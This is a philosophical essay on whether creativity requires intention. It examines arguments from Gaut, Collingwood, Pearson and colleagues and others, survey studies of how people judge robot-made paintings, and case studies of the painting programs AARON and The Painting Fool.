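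Langland-Hassan also cites AI systems' strong results on creativity tests as evidence that they are creative. Erik Guzik and colleagues gave a verbal battery of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to 24 undergraduates and, in eight separate sessions, to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The tasks included listing unusual uses for an object and guessing the consequences of an event. GPT-4's best session equalled or beat the best student on fluency, flexibility and originality. Langland-Hassan argues that anyone who denies that GPT-4 was creative must say that the test is invalid or valid only for people.

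Gaut's side can reasonably say that the test is valid only for people. It scores answers, and when a student gives original answers, it is safe to assume that the student was trying to think of some. The two sides disagree about whether the same answers from a program are evidence of the same process.

### Creative ability

Pearson and colleagues try to repair the tuning account by turning it into an account of ability. They argue that when we call someone creative, we infer that the person's mind is organised so that they could produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random, and that this ability was the main cause of what they made. On this account, the visitor doesn't count as creative because nothing suggests that they could do it again.

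On this account, a maker's intentions still matter, but only as evidence of creative ability. A billiards player can show that a shot was not luck by naming a pocket and then potting the ball in it, or by potting ball after ball without naming any pocket. Pearson and colleagues list several other kinds of evidence, including repeated success, adapting to obstacles, being able to explain one's choices, and having been designed for the job. They apply this to Emily Brontë, who published only one novel. *Wuthering Heights* took time and careful planning, and Brontë overcame many obstacles in writing it, so it is reasonable to infer that she could have written others.

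The account also explains why a great painter who trips over the paints has not achieved anything creative, since the painter's ability did not cause the spill. A harder case is the painter from the previous section whose hand shook at the thought of adding a red streak to her seascape. Her talent let her imagine exactly the right streak, and imagining it made her so nervous that she spilled the paint. Her creative ability is an important cause of the streak, but the streak doesn't seem to be a creative achievement. So the ability has to cause the result *in the right way*, a requirement that Davidson despaired of explaining for intentions.

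Pearson and colleagues' treatment of goals also raises a problem. They say that a creative system must work in a goal-directed way, and they use this to exclude random production. But they also want to make sense of people who call evolution creative, and they describe evolution as blind. Requiring goals would exclude evolution and bring their account close to a weak form of the condition they reject. Without that requirement, it is less clear why the tree should be excluded.

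Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, accepts a weak form of the agency requirement. She argues that philosophers' reasons for requiring agency don't justify requiring intentional action, which is usually thought to need mental states. A minimal kind of agency, which consists in being directed at an end, would be enough. That seems right about the paint knocked onto the canvas, since the visitor's stumble wasn't directed at making a picture. But a thermostat is arguably directed at an end too, so something else must distinguish creative systems from thermostats.

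Helliwell suggests understanding flair as skill. Gaut describes a skill as something that not everyone has, that counts as an accomplishment, and that one can practise and learn. Helliwell argues that some image generators meet this description. For example, only some programs can make good pictures, and they learned to do so in training.

Programs that play games are a less clear case. Gaut dismissed the chess computer Deep Blue as uncreative because it searched mechanically through possible positions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also searched, but it used what it had learned to decide which moves were worth considering. Helliwell is not convinced that Gaut's objection to mechanical search rules out creativity in AlphaGo, though she bases her argument on the image generators. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until it made a move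 that no human would have played, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

### The phrase "creative AI"

Pearson and colleagues think a theory of creativity should explain usage like Lee's. To see whether such usage is spreading, they counted how often "creative AI" appears in Google's collection of scanned books and in a large collection of online news, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". "Creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017, and it has also become more common in the news.

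Pearson and colleagues admit that some of these authors may be denying that creative AI is possible, and that others may not have thought about it much. The counts also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. People wrote far more about AI over the years counted, so the phrase would have become more common even if writers were no readier than before to call AI creative. "Creative AI" may also often mean software for creative work. Brainard notes that people call a painter's brush a creative tool without meaning that the brush is creative.

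If people really are becoming more willing to call AI creative, defenders of the intentional agency condition can say that these people are mistaken, and that they may have forgotten to ask whether the program intended anything or may wrongly assume that it did. Pearson and colleagues object that this dismisses too much of what people say, including what experts say. The objection has some force against Paul and Stokes, because their sunset example relies on how people talk, and so they can't ignore changes in how people talk.

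Paul and Stokes have a better defence in another argument, about how people justify calling something creative. Maggie points to a painting by Jackson Pollock and calls it creative, and Phil asks her why. She may say that it looks unlike earlier paintings, but she will probably go on to describe how Pollock walked over the canvas dripping paint and what he was trying to express. If people defend "creative" in this way when challenged, the process matters to them even when they seem to be talking only about the picture. Counting phrases can't show how the people who wrote them would have answered Phil. Still, someone asked to justify calling AlphaGo creative could also describe a process, and that process need not include an intention.

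The disagreement may arise partly because people use "creativity" in two senses. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi separate a functionalist view of creativity, which looks at the observable features of what a system produces, from an ontological view, which looks at the process behind it. They conclude that agents built on language models are creative in the functionalist sense but lack important parts of creativity in the ontological sense. The intentional agency condition is plausible only for the ontological sense.

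### The argument from praise

A separate argument for the condition starts from the fact that "creative" is usually a compliment. Paul and Stokes, and others, reason roughly as follows:

1. To call people creative is to praise them.
2. Praise is appropriate only for things that someone is responsible for.
3. People are responsible, in the relevant sense, only for what they do as agents acting on intentions.
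4. So it is appropriate to call people creative only for what they do as agents acting on intentions.

In support, Paul and Stokes offer sentences that sound wrong, such as "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it." It would be just as odd to say that Einstein's special theory of relativity is creative but he deserves no credit for it.

The argument is open to several objections. People can call the inventor of a torture device creative and feel only horror, so "creative" is not always praise. Even when it is, people also praise things that nobody did on purpose, such as a singer's natural voice. Langland-Hassan thinks that we are simply inclined to praise artists and that it makes no sense to praise flukes, but it doesn't follow that everything we praise was intended. The argument's conclusion also differs from the intentional agency condition, because it concerns when it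 is appropriate to *call* someone creative, whereas the condition concerns when someone *is* creative. A teacher, for example, can wonder whether a pupil is creative without praising anyone.

Pearson and colleagues keep part of the idea. They think "creative" expresses approval of an ability to produce new and valuable things, and that this approval becomes praise only when we are talking about a person. This explains why calling a program creative can sound like a compliment. It doesn't fully explain why the sentence about *Guernica* sounds wrong, but that sentence may sound wrong because everyone knows Picasso painted it.

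Brainard strengthens the argument by explaining how creative people are responsible for their work. She draws on the philosopher Gary Watson, who holds that a person is responsible for an action, in one sense, if it shows what they stand for. In 2023, she asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and received a funny, admiring one. She argues that it would be absurd to conclude that ChatGPT has a sense of humour or appreciates cheese. The sonnet therefore does not show what ChatGPT stands for, so ChatGPT is not responsible for it in Watson's sense.

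This may ask too much of human writers. A copywriter who can't stand cheese can still write a creative advertisement for it. Brainard could answer that the advertisement shows her commitment to doing her job well. The question about ChatGPT would then be whether it has any commitments of that kind, and its lack of a taste for cheese doesn't settle that.

### Two carpenters

Brainard thinks that creativity requires curiosity as well as agency. In her main example, two carpenters each build a beautiful dollhouse. One chooses an elaborate plan from a library book and follows every step. The other has only a vague idea of what she wants, and tries things out and changes them as she goes. Brainard judges that only the second carpenter is creative. She explains this by Gaut's principle that people who are being creative can't know in advance exactly what they will make and how.

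Brainard then argues that creative people always gain the kind of thing inquiry aims at, such as knowledge or understanding, and that they gain it by exercising their agency. It would be surprising if these two facts were unrelated, so she concludes that creative people must be acting partly in order to find something out. She calls this motivation curiosity.

However, the carpenters differ in motive as well as method. In Brainard's example, the one with the book is working on a commission and doesn't want to learn anything, while the one who improvises wants to see what she can build. We can separate the two differences by imagining a third carpenter who is bored and needs the money, but has lost the book and has to improvise. If her dollhouse is as original as the second carpenter's, it seems harsh to deny that she was creative. Brainard could reply that even she wants to find out what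 will work. But that is a very minimal kind of curiosity, and it is not obvious that a program searching for a solution lacks it.

Brainard's case against AI also depends on the chatbots of 2023. She argues that they lacked curiosity because they pursued nothing unless told to, and because ChatGPT, given a chance to show curiosity, said it had no preferences. But a chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence either way. Langland-Hassan reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it had aims when asked. Brainard also relies on the finding that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue" in which to examine its work before answering. Many recent models write working notes before they answer, so that part of her argument no longer applies to them. Her claim that nothing a model learns *matters* to it is harder to test, and working notes alone don't refute it.

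### Whether the intention has to be conscious

Pearson and colleagues define intentional agency as acting on goals that one *consciously* represents and desires. Paul and Stokes state the condition without mentioning consciousness, and this difference greatly affects the arguments.

If the intention has to be conscious, it is easier to deny that AI systems are creative, since one only has to deny that they are conscious. But the accident argument doesn't support this stronger condition. The visitor is conscious the whole time but has no intention of any kind, and the example would be the same if unconscious intentions were possible. The stronger condition is also easier to attack. Paul Simon says he consciously tries *not* to think about what a song should say. If he is right about himself, his songs are a problem for anyone who thinks a creative intention must be conscious, but he may still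 have intentions he is unaware of.

Pearson and colleagues quote the philosopher T. McClelland, who thinks this part of the debate has reached a "dialectical stalemate". People who believe in artificial creativity can say, without weakening their position, that agency doesn't require consciousness, and their opponents can insist that it does. Neither side has an example that the other has to accept.

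The stalemate is about consciousness, though, and there is still a good deal to investigate without resolving it. Pearson and colleagues assume that AI systems can't even approximately represent their output before producing it, and researchers can test this by examining a model while it writes. Bratman's account of intention requires consistency, coherence and stability, but doesn't mention consciousness. If creativity requires intention in Bratman's sense, evidence about how a system plans would be relevant whether or not the system is conscious.

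### What people think of robot painters

Many of these arguments rest on what people would say, so it helps to ask them. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul show readers a series of striking pictures, then reveal that a program made them. They predict that readers will still find the pictures striking but will hesitate to call the program creative.

Mikalonytė and Kneer (2022), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Art?*, ran two experiments using a story close to Gaut's. They recruited 693 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 511 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each person read about either a woman or an autonomous robot in an art studio. In some versions, the woman or robot decides to create a piece of art and splashes paint onto a canvas. In others, the woman or robot is tidying up and brushes against some jars, which spill.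 The result looks like an abstract painting in the first experiment and a fairly realistic local landscape in the second. Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

The table combines the two experiments. It shows roughly how much of the variation in the ratings each difference between the stories explains, leaving aside the effects of the other differences.

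| Statement | Human or robot | Intended or accidental |
|---|---|---|
| The painting is art | 1% | 4% |
| The painting was made by an artist | 29% | 11% |
| The agent wanted to make a painting | 16% | 48% |
| The agent believed they were making a painting | 14% | 57% |
| The agent intentionally made a painting | 7% | 57% |

Mikalonytė and Kneer found that people were almost as willing to call the robot's painting art as the human's, with no significant difference for the landscape. But people were much less willing to call the robot an artist, by more than a full standard deviation in both experiments. This fits Stokes and Paul's prediction about pictures and programs.

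People gave higher ratings for both "art" and "artist" when the painting was deliberate. Mikalonytė and Kneer conclude that on the ordinary view a painting can be art even if no one intended it. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the average ratings for accidental paintings were close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that people were unsure or disagreed with one another.

The ratings for "artist" are stranger, because on average people rated the woman who had spilled the paint by accident higher than the robot that had set out to paint. Perhaps they assumed that a woman tidying an art studio was an artist by profession. In any case, their answers seem to depend heavily on what kind of being made the painting, not only on whether it meant to. Although people had read that the robot "decides to create a piece of art", their average rating for whether it had made the painting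 intentionally was no higher than the midpoint in the abstract version.

None of the five statements contains the word "creative", so the experiments test Gaut's verdict only indirectly. Someone might think the spilled paint is art and still agree with Gaut that the person who spilled it was not creative.

Moruzzi (2023), in *Creative Agents*, describes a survey about creativity. In July 2021, 161 people read short stories in which a human, an AI system or a team of both painted a picture or discovered a vaccine. They rated the AI systems as significantly less creative than humans doing the same work, and as having less agency. The more agency people saw in a maker, the more creative they thought it was. In their comments, most people described the AI system as a tool, even when the story presented it as a partner.

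We would expect this if people think creativity requires agency, but a general distrust of machines could lower both ratings. People might also decide first that a maker is creative and then credit it with agency. Moruzzi notes that the survey predates the surge of interest in generative AI, and that people now used to talking with such systems might answer differently. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which most people in the United States did not believe AI is conscious. If many of those people would still call an AI system creative, they can't be using the word in a sense that requires conscious intention.

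## A poet who does not know how the poem will end: how specific a creative intention must be

Gaut's principle that creative people can't know in advance exactly what they will make is hard to reconcile with the idea that they must intend it. Suppose Ruth is writing a poem. If she already has the exact words, she has finished creating the poem and is only copying it out. If she doesn't, it is hard to see how she can intend *that* poem, since she can't yet tell it apart from the others she might write. It seems to follow that nobody intends the specific thing they create until they have created it.

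This doesn't refute the intentional agency condition, which doesn't specify what a creative person must intend. But if Ruth didn't have to intend the poem, we need to know what she had to intend instead, and why the visitor who knocked over the paints while intending only to walk through the studio doesn't count as creative.

In *The Principles of Art*, the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1938) held that a composer makes a tune in his head and that the marks on the paper are only notation. If Ruth composed her poem this way, she could have intended it when she wrote it down, but this moves the puzzle to an earlier time, because we can still ask whether she had the poem in mind before she composed it in her head.

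### The table and the dancing man

Collingwood defined craft as the power to produce a preconceived result by consciously controlled action. A carpenter must know precisely what table he is going to make. Someone who imagines a table somewhere between two feet by four and three by six is not a craftsman by Collingwood's definition. An artist doesn't need such a plan. A poet may make up verses on a walk, altering lines until he likes them, and a sculptor playing with clay may find it turning into a little dancing man.

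Collingwood explained the poet's uncertainty by arguing that art expresses emotion. At first the poet feels only a disturbance that he can't identify, and he discovers what he feels by finding words for it. His effort has a direction, but he can't foresee where it will end. Collingwood concluded that no artist, in so far as he is an artist, can set out to write a tragedy or an elegy, because he would have to know which emotion he was expressing before he had expressed it. This is hard to believe, since some poets agree to write an elegy for a friend's funeral and write a good one. Collingwood could answer that setting out to write an elegy belongs to the craft in their work. He allowed that the greatest works may always contain some planning, and warned against treating the absence of a plan as the essence of art.

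Collingwood's account of craft also extends the puzzle beyond poets. However exact a joiner's measurements are, he says, other tables could in principle share them. So even the joiner doesn't intend everything about his table, such as a knot in one of the legs. Someone also has to make the plan, and anyone who forms an exact intention starts without it. An engineer who works out a plan for a bridge need not be following a plan for making plans, and Collingwood counts working out the plan as creation.

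Collingwood also says that an artist wants "a certain thing" and not just a thing of a certain kind. An artist can want a certain thing without being able to say which, because what would satisfy a person can be more exact than anything they can describe beforehand. Someone trying to remember a neighbour's name, for example, can reject "Marion" and "Maureen" at once and recognise "Miriam" when they think of it. The comparison is imperfect because the neighbour had a name all along, whereas several different lines might have satisfied the poet equally well.

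### The rifleman

In 1958 the American philosopher Vincent Tomas compared the artist with a rifleman, a comparison that Glickman (1976) sets out and criticises in *Creativity in the Arts*. The rifleman knows what his target is and how to hit it, so if he misses, he has failed to follow the rules. The artist doesn't know at first what the target is, but he feels that he is heading somewhere and can tell that certain directions are wrong. When he takes one, he feels a kind of kick and tries something else, which Tomas called critical control.

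Some writers seem to exercise no such control, because the work pours out of them. Tomas answered that even Nietzsche, who wrote *Zarathustra* this way, presumably reread it later and judged that it expressed what he thought. Glickman finds this paradoxical, since the book would be the same if Nietzsche had never reread it. He adds that any artist can look over a work, creative or not, and that many artists have gone wrong without feeling a kick.

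These are good objections to critical control as an account of what makes someone creative, but it is more useful as an account of what someone intended. If Ruth crosses out a line because it sounds pompous, she intends to get rid of the pomposity even if she has no idea what to write instead. But approving of something is different from having intended it. Reading over the sentences he had already written could not make Nietzsche have intended them, just as the visitor who admires the spilled paint did not spill it on purpose. Approval can lead to an intention to publish exactly these words, which is as specific as an intention can be, but it comes after the writing is over.

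Monroe Beardsley, in *On the Creation of Art* (1965), likewise thought that artists proceed by criticizing the work so far, without a goal fixed in advance. An opening line suggests some continuations and rules out others, the poet picks one, and the choice raises new problems. On this view, Ruth makes many intentional choices that add up to a poem she never aimed at as a whole. Beardsley did not think the lack of an overall aim affected the poem's value. Stokes, in *A Metaphysics of Creativity*, quotes him as holding that aesthetic value would be the same if an animal, a computer or a volcano had produced the work. Beardsley also located creativity in the finished work, and Stokes objects that this conflicts with basic intuitions about creativity. Even if Beardsley is right about value, a reader can still ask which parts of a good poem its author meant.

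### Outlines and activities

Paisley Livingston, in *Art and Intention* (2005), draws on planning theories of intention like Bratman's. A plan can be partial, so Ruth can intend to write a short poem about her father and leave the rest for later. As she works, she settles more of it, and each decision limits what she can do next. She intends the finished poem from the start under a general description ("a short poem about my father") and comes to intend many of its details as she settles on them.

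Glickman's view of the word "create" makes this more plausible. He thinks it works like "win", which names an achievement rather than something a runner does in addition to running. A runner can intend to win without intending to win by a particular margin or in a particular time. Similarly, Ruth can intend to create a good poem without knowing what will be good about it.

Outlines can change, though. A poem that Ruth began as an elegy might turn into a joke about the vicar. It would then fulfil her latest intention but not her first, so whether she intended it depends on which point in the writing we mean. This doesn't seem to be a defect in Livingston's account, because it fairly describes how people write.

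Another possible answer is that the artist intends only the activity. Collingwood's sculptor at first intends to play with the clay, not to make anything in particular. This answer also fits a musician who starts improvising with no tune in mind. It implies that the sculptor made the dancing man by acting intentionally but did not intend to make a dancing man, at least until he noticed the figure. This is a rather permissive account of creative intention. Someone who shakes a box of word cards and tips them onto the floor to see what comes out is also acting intentionally, but if a couplet appears, they did not intend it any more than the visitor intended the picture.

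### Four drafts of a couplet

Suppose Ruth's brother asks her for two rhyming lines to read at a gathering in memory of their father. She decides to write about the clock in his hall, which nobody has wound since he died. So far she intends a couplet, about the clock, that is sad without being sentimental. She has no words in mind. She writes:

*My father's clock has stopped at ten to four.*
*No one can make it tick now any more.*

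She meant the lines to rhyme, but she chose "four" without much thought. "Any more" is padding, and it bothers her. The line is also false, since the clock only needs winding. She crosses it out, intending to replace it with something true:

*My father's clock has stopped at ten to four.*
*The key is still behind its little door.*

The key got in because it really is there and because "door" rhymes. Reading the lines back, Ruth sees that the key is what matters, because anyone in the family could start the clock and nobody does. She had not intended to say this when she sat down. Now she does, and she wants "key" to be the last word. She settles on that before she has a line to put it in, and it forces her to change the first line, which no longer rhymes:

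*My father's clock has stopped at ten to three.*
*I dust it, and I do not touch the key.*

This is nearly right, but "do not" could describe a single afternoon, and she wants years. She tries "never". She also replaces "it" with "the case", so that listeners will picture her hands staying on the outside:

*My father's clock has stopped at ten to three.*
*I dust the case and never touch the key.*

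She reads it aloud twice and leaves it alone.

Ruth did not have this couplet in mind before the fourth draft, but it would be misleading to say that she did not intend it. Anscombe's question "Why?" helps if we ask it about one feature at a time. Ruth can say why the couplet ends on "key" and why it has "never" in it. She can also say why the clock stopped at ten to three, although her only reason is that she needed a rhyme, and another time that rhymed would have done. She did not intend to repeat the hard sound at the start of "clock", "case" and "key", and if someone asks why she did, she will say that she hadn't noticed.

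She also didn't intend to allude to Rupert Brooke, who asks in his poem about the village of Grantchester whether the church clock stands at ten to three. Perhaps she read it at school and the phrase came from memory. The echo would then be neither intended nor pure chance, a possibility that Langland-Hassan's talk of tuning allows for. If her brother points it out and she keeps the line, she will knowingly let the echo stand, much as Bratman's runner knowingly wears down his sneakers, but she still won't have been aiming at it when she wrote the line.

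### Songs that come by themselves

Many artists describe a less deliberate process than Ruth's. Pearson and colleagues credit Langland-Hassan and Margaret Boden, who wrote about creativity and computers, with arguing that most artists are not usually pursuing conscious intentions when they are being creative. They add that artists often have no clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they made it. Langland-Hassan's example is Neil Young, who says he stops writing when he starts to think.

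Even if Young has no conscious intention about what a song will say, he presumably picks up the guitar to write one, and he would not be content with something that wasn't a song. He also seems to stop on purpose when he starts to think, to protect a way of working that suits him. So he intends to write a song and to write it without deliberating. His intention is much less specific than Ruth's was by her third draft, but it is the same general kind of intention she began with.

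A person may have been looking for an idea even if it arrives unbidden. Glickman describes being asked whether he remembers a man called George Spelvin. He can't, so he puts the question aside, and some time later he remembers who Spelvin is. He uses the example to mock a theory that creative work goes through much the same stages, since remembering who someone is hardly counts as creative. But although the memory came by itself, he had been trying to remember Spelvin. A verse that comes to Young while he is washing up might fulfil an earlier intention in the same way.

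Coleridge is a better case for Boden and Langland-Hassan. He said that "Kubla Khan" came to him in his sleep, and people don't usually fall asleep intending to compose. If the story is true, which many scholars doubt, he had no intention while the poem was forming. When he woke up, he had an exact intention to write down the lines he remembered. If most art came about like this, intention would have little to do with making it. But composing in a dream seems rare, even among poets who dislike planning.

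Young's intention to write a song can't explain why he wrote this one and not another. Langland-Hassan's idea of tuning explains that better. Many features of Young's songs may be like Ruth's echo of Brooke, which she produced without intending to.

### The standard that people meet

Some makers begin with a detailed blueprint and some with almost nothing, but most are probably somewhere in between, like Ruth. They intend a thing of a certain kind, settle on some of its features before producing them, reject what doesn't fit, and leave in a good deal they haven't noticed. For someone to have intended a feature, it seems enough that they settled on it before it was there, that this shaped what they made, and that they would have regarded its absence as a failure unless they had changed their mind. Ruth meets this standard for "key" but not for the echo of Brooke. Young may meet it for little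 more than the fact that the work is a song.

Tomas rejected the view that creating is simply producing something new and valuable, partly because a computer would then be as creative as Beethoven if it produced an equally great and original symphony. He thought creation had to be an action, involving intention and critical control. But on his own account, Beethoven did not foresee his symphony while he was creating it, so a lack of foresight can't disqualify the computer either. Tomas would have to show that the computer exercised no critical control, or that its control was not intentional, and whether he could depends on how the computer works.

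Pearson and colleagues argue that neither the programmers nor the users of a large image generator intend what it produces, partly because none of them can accurately envision it. By that strict standard, Ruth did not intend her couplet either. A user who asks for a red vase on a table intends the vase to be red, whether or not they intend the shape of its neck. People's idea of what they will make is much closer to the approximate representation that Pearson and colleagues think the programs lack than to an accurate one.

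We already know that people have intentions, but whether machines do is in dispute. That is a good reason to demand better evidence that a machine has an intention, but not to demand that the intention be more detailed. If a program settled on the last word of a line before writing the words leading up to it, its goal would be as specific as Ruth's was when she decided to end on "key". The program might still not intend that word, for example because nothing in it amounted to commitment, but failing to foresee the rest of the poem would not rule out the intention.

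## Painting programs with stated aims: whether the intention belongs to the program or to people

To find out whether a language model has settled on the last word of a line, someone has to look inside it. Two well-known painting programs are easier to examine because people wrote their rules by hand and published descriptions of them. AARON chose what to draw next without aiming for any particular picture. The Painting Fool stored an aim, painted a picture and then measured the result against that aim. People agree that The Painting Fool contained a goal but disagree about whose goal it was.

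### How AARON chose what to draw

Harold Cohen was an established painter when he began writing AARON in the early 1970s. Cohen's *What is an Image?*, from about 1978, describes a version of the program with about three hundred if-then rules. The program had no stock of shapes and took no input. It began each drawing with a blank sheet and kept a record of what it had drawn to decide what to do next.

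The rules worked at several levels. The top level controlled the whole drawing, including when to stop. Below it, one part of the program searched for space and another developed individual figures. Under a typical rule, the next figure would be closed if the last one was open, the drawing already had enough open figures and enough room was left. Other rules might then divide the closed figure, shade it or put something inside it.

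The lowest levels drew the lines. AARON fixed each line's start and end points and its direction at both, but not the path between them. It steered towards one intermediate point after another, checking its position as it went. Cohen compares this to turning a car off a main road into a narrow driveway, which a driver does by making constant corrections.

AARON chose at random, within limits, when its rules left several options open. For example, half of its closed loops had two sides and about a third had three. Cohen explained in the Los Angeles Times' *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1986) that the program chose randomly when it had no basis for preferring one option. Ana the potter did much the same when she picked one of two equally good glazes.

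Cohen was willing to use the word "intention" for the small steps. He writes that at the start of each stage of a figure the program knows "what the current intention is" but not what shape will result. A figure that AARON had decided to close might turn out so long and thin that nothing would fit inside it, and the program then had to continue in some other way. No part of the program represented the finished drawing. Beardsley's poet also works without aiming at the whole, but she criticises the poem so far, whereas Cohen says that AARON had no critical judgement and could not tell a better drawing from a worse one. (The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* describes feedback that evaluated the "success" of a composition. In Cohen's account of the 1978 version, the feedback concerned such things as the size of a figure and the room that remained.)

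In *How to Make a Drawing*, Cohen (1982) says he was certain that AARON had no intention of representing the subjects people saw in its drawings, since it knew less about how animals look than a two-year-old does. Visitors to exhibitions in Kassel and Amsterdam saw animals, fish and landscapes, and one recognised the Twin Peaks of San Francisco. Cohen thought viewers bring their own meanings to a drawing and credit them to the artist. To do so they need some sign that the marks were intentional, and the sign can be an illusion. He says AARON generated the "implication" of intention.

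That answer fits the later versions less well. By the time of Cohen's *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* (1988), AARON was drawing people among plants, using rules about how bodies move and how plants grow. In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (1995), Cohen explains that he wanted the top level to specify only something like "seated", and the lower levels to work out where the body's weight should fall. When such a drawing showed a seated woman, a state inside the program had specified that she would sit, so visitors were no longer reading the subject into random curves. Cohen still thought AARON proved only that machines could do some things that would require thought in a person, not that they could think or be creative.

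### A portrait in seven steps

Simon Colton, a computer scientist, began The Painting Fool in 2001 in the hope that people would one day take the program seriously as an artist. In July 2013, he and Dan Ventura showed it at a gallery in Paris, where it offered to paint visitors. Colton and Ventura, in *You Can’t Know my Mind*, describe each session as follows:

1. **Setting a mood.** Before the visitor sat down, the software had been collecting articles from the *Guardian* and scoring how upbeat or downbeat each was. The average over ten recent articles put the program into one of six "moods": very positive, positive, experimental, reflective, negative or very negative.
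2. **Declining to paint.** In a very negative mood, the program sent the visitor away without a portrait. It printed an explanation that included the most negative phrase from the most negative article.
3. **Choosing a quality.** Otherwise, it picked an adjective to convey. A positive mood led to one of nine upbeat adjectives, such as "colorful", a negative mood to one of six downbeat ones, such as "bleary", and an experimental mood to one of eleven neutral ones, such as "glazed". In a reflective mood, it picked an adjective that it had previously failed to convey.
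4. **Making a "conception".** The software asked the visitor to smile, look sad or pull an unusual face, and extracted a picture from the video. From a thousand image filters it chose one likely to suit the adjective, applied it to the face and to an abstract background, and drew the outlines of the face on top.
5. **Painting.** It reproduced the conception in simulated paint, pencil or pastel, which took between a few minutes and about twenty. Visitors could watch a hand doing this on a screen.
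6. **Checking.** A neural network for the chosen adjective scored both the conception and the finished portrait. The software compared the scores and printed the portrait with a commentary on the back.
7. **Learning.** The result changed how likely the program was to use the same painting style for that adjective again. It learned, for example, that pencils were better for bleary portraits and paints for busy ones.

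Colton, Halskov and colleagues, in *The Painting Fool Sees! New Projects with the Automated Painter*, add the thresholds for the check. A portrait was satisfactory if it scored between 95% and 105% of the conception's score, a success above 105% and a great achievement above 110%, with similar grades of failure below 95%. (They count eight painting styles where the earlier paper counts seven.)

In one session, the program was in a negative mood and picked "bleary". It chose a filter that drained the colour from the picture, then painted the portrait. According to the commentary, the portrait was very bleary, as bleary as the conception, and also bleached, which suited the mood.

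Under the thresholds, a portrait that departed from the conception could count as a great achievement if the network scored it as more bleary. So the program was aiming for a bleary portrait of this visitor, and the conception was a standard to match or beat rather than a blueprint. That aim is about as specific as Ruth's first idea for her couplet, that it should be about the clock and sad without being sentimental.

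The check was rough. The networks had been trained on pictures that volunteers labelled with adjectives, and they measured only simple features of colour, lighting, texture and shape. Colton and colleagues had to discard some, such as a network for "red" that scored a green picture above a red one. The network that assessed the portrait had also helped to choose the filter, so an error in how it measured bleariness would have affected both the aim and the assessment.

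The check also came too late to improve the portrait. If the painting was turning out too crisp, the program could not detect this and change its brushwork, an ability that Colton and Ventura hoped to add. AARON corrected its lines as it drew them, but it had no overall aim to guide the corrections. A later portrait by The Painting Fool, of the researcher Geraint Wiggins, partly combined an overall aim with correction during painting. The software divided a photograph into 150 regions and lines, tried ten styles for each on the canvas, and kept the one that came closest to the photograph. This gave it some of the guidance that the nervous painter lacked when her hand shook and spilled red paint across her seascape.

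### Whether the aim was derived

A derived intention is one we credit to a thing only because of what its makers or users intend. A road sign is meant to send lorries round the village only because the council intends them to go that way. If The Painting Fool's aims were derived in this way, a person must have intended what the program aimed at.

Colton and colleagues accept that when software makes something, the intention usually comes from its author or user. They say that in Paris they raised their own intentions "to the meta-level". They intended the software to paint portraits, entertain the sitters and learn about its own styles, while the software determined the aim of each session. Nobody in the gallery intended a particular visitor's portrait to be bleary, and Colton could not have predicted it without knowing that day's news.

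It doesn't follow that the program intended it. Suppose Ana rolls a die to decide which of six glazes to use, and it comes up green. She didn't intend to use green before the roll, and the die never intends anything. Her intention begins when she accepts the result and starts planning around it. In The Painting Fool, other software then used the result, so the question is whether that software treated "bleary" the way Ana treats green.

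Judged by Williams's five marks of intention, the stored adjective clearly had a directive function, because it governed the choice of filter and the program counted a shortfall as a failure. It was fairly abstract, and it could reach some way into the future, since a failed adjective might return in a later reflective mood. But commitment and planning were weak. The program stuck to "bleary" for twenty minutes because it had no way to reconsider, and no other aim competed with it. It chose means to its end, but always in an order that its programmers had fixed. The Painting Fool could not have added a step to its plan, whereas Ana could buy more green glaze, borrow some or change the design if hers ran out.

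Colton and Ventura wanted people to be able to "project" words such as "intentionality" onto the program's behaviour, so that it would be harder to call the program uncreative. They did not go as far as claiming that it had intentions. They asked dozens of visitors for a good reason to call it uncreative and heard none that convinced them. This is weak evidence, because they had made the program themselves and their posters had explained its behaviour to visitors in terms of moods and happiness. They also say that they did not set out to study the audience.

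### Asking the program why

In 2017, Colton co-wrote a criticism of his own program, The Painting Fool. In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton imagine that the program can answer any question but has to tell the truth. If a visitor asks why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it can mention the newspaper article that set its mood. If the visitor asks why it was reading the newspaper, it has to answer that its programmer told it to. The programmer did so to give it an interesting backstory, which it needed to appear more creative. The explanation of its creative behaviour therefore ends with a person's wish for it to look creative.

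Guckelsberger and colleagues call this a circularity, and think any program built from hand-written rules would have it too. Enabling the program to give more reasons only postpones the problem. Michael Cook and Colton had devised a way for software to invent consistent preferences, so that it could truthfully say it chose a colour because it preferred it. But a visitor could ask why it had those preferences, and the answer would again lead back to the programmer.

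Anscombe asked "Why?" to find out whether an action was intentional, and one reason was enough. Guckelsberger and colleagues keep asking to find out whose goal it is, and people also run out of answers eventually. Ana makes vases to pay for a cottage by the sea, and she wants to live by the sea because she grew up there, which she didn't choose. But her last answer is about something she wants, while The Painting Fool's second answer is already about what Colton wants. A chain of reasons can also pass through someone else's wishes and return to one's own. For example, an employee who glazes tiles because the boss said so may obey the boss to earn a living.

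### Goals that come from staying alive

Guckelsberger and colleagues deny that the questions have to go on for ever. They propose that a system owns its goals if those goals come from its need to keep itself in existence. They take the idea from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, who set two conditions for an artificial agent with purposes of its own:

- It must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, as a living cell does.
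- It must be able to regulate its dealings with its surroundings so as to stay within the limits of what it can survive.

A bacterium meets both conditions. It falls apart if it stops taking in food, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Guckelsberger and colleagues add that such a system will sometimes face threats it has never met. If it survives by responding in a new way, the response is both new and valuable by the system's own standard. They call this adaptive creativity and think any living thing can have it, which would include the tree that Gaut said was not creative.

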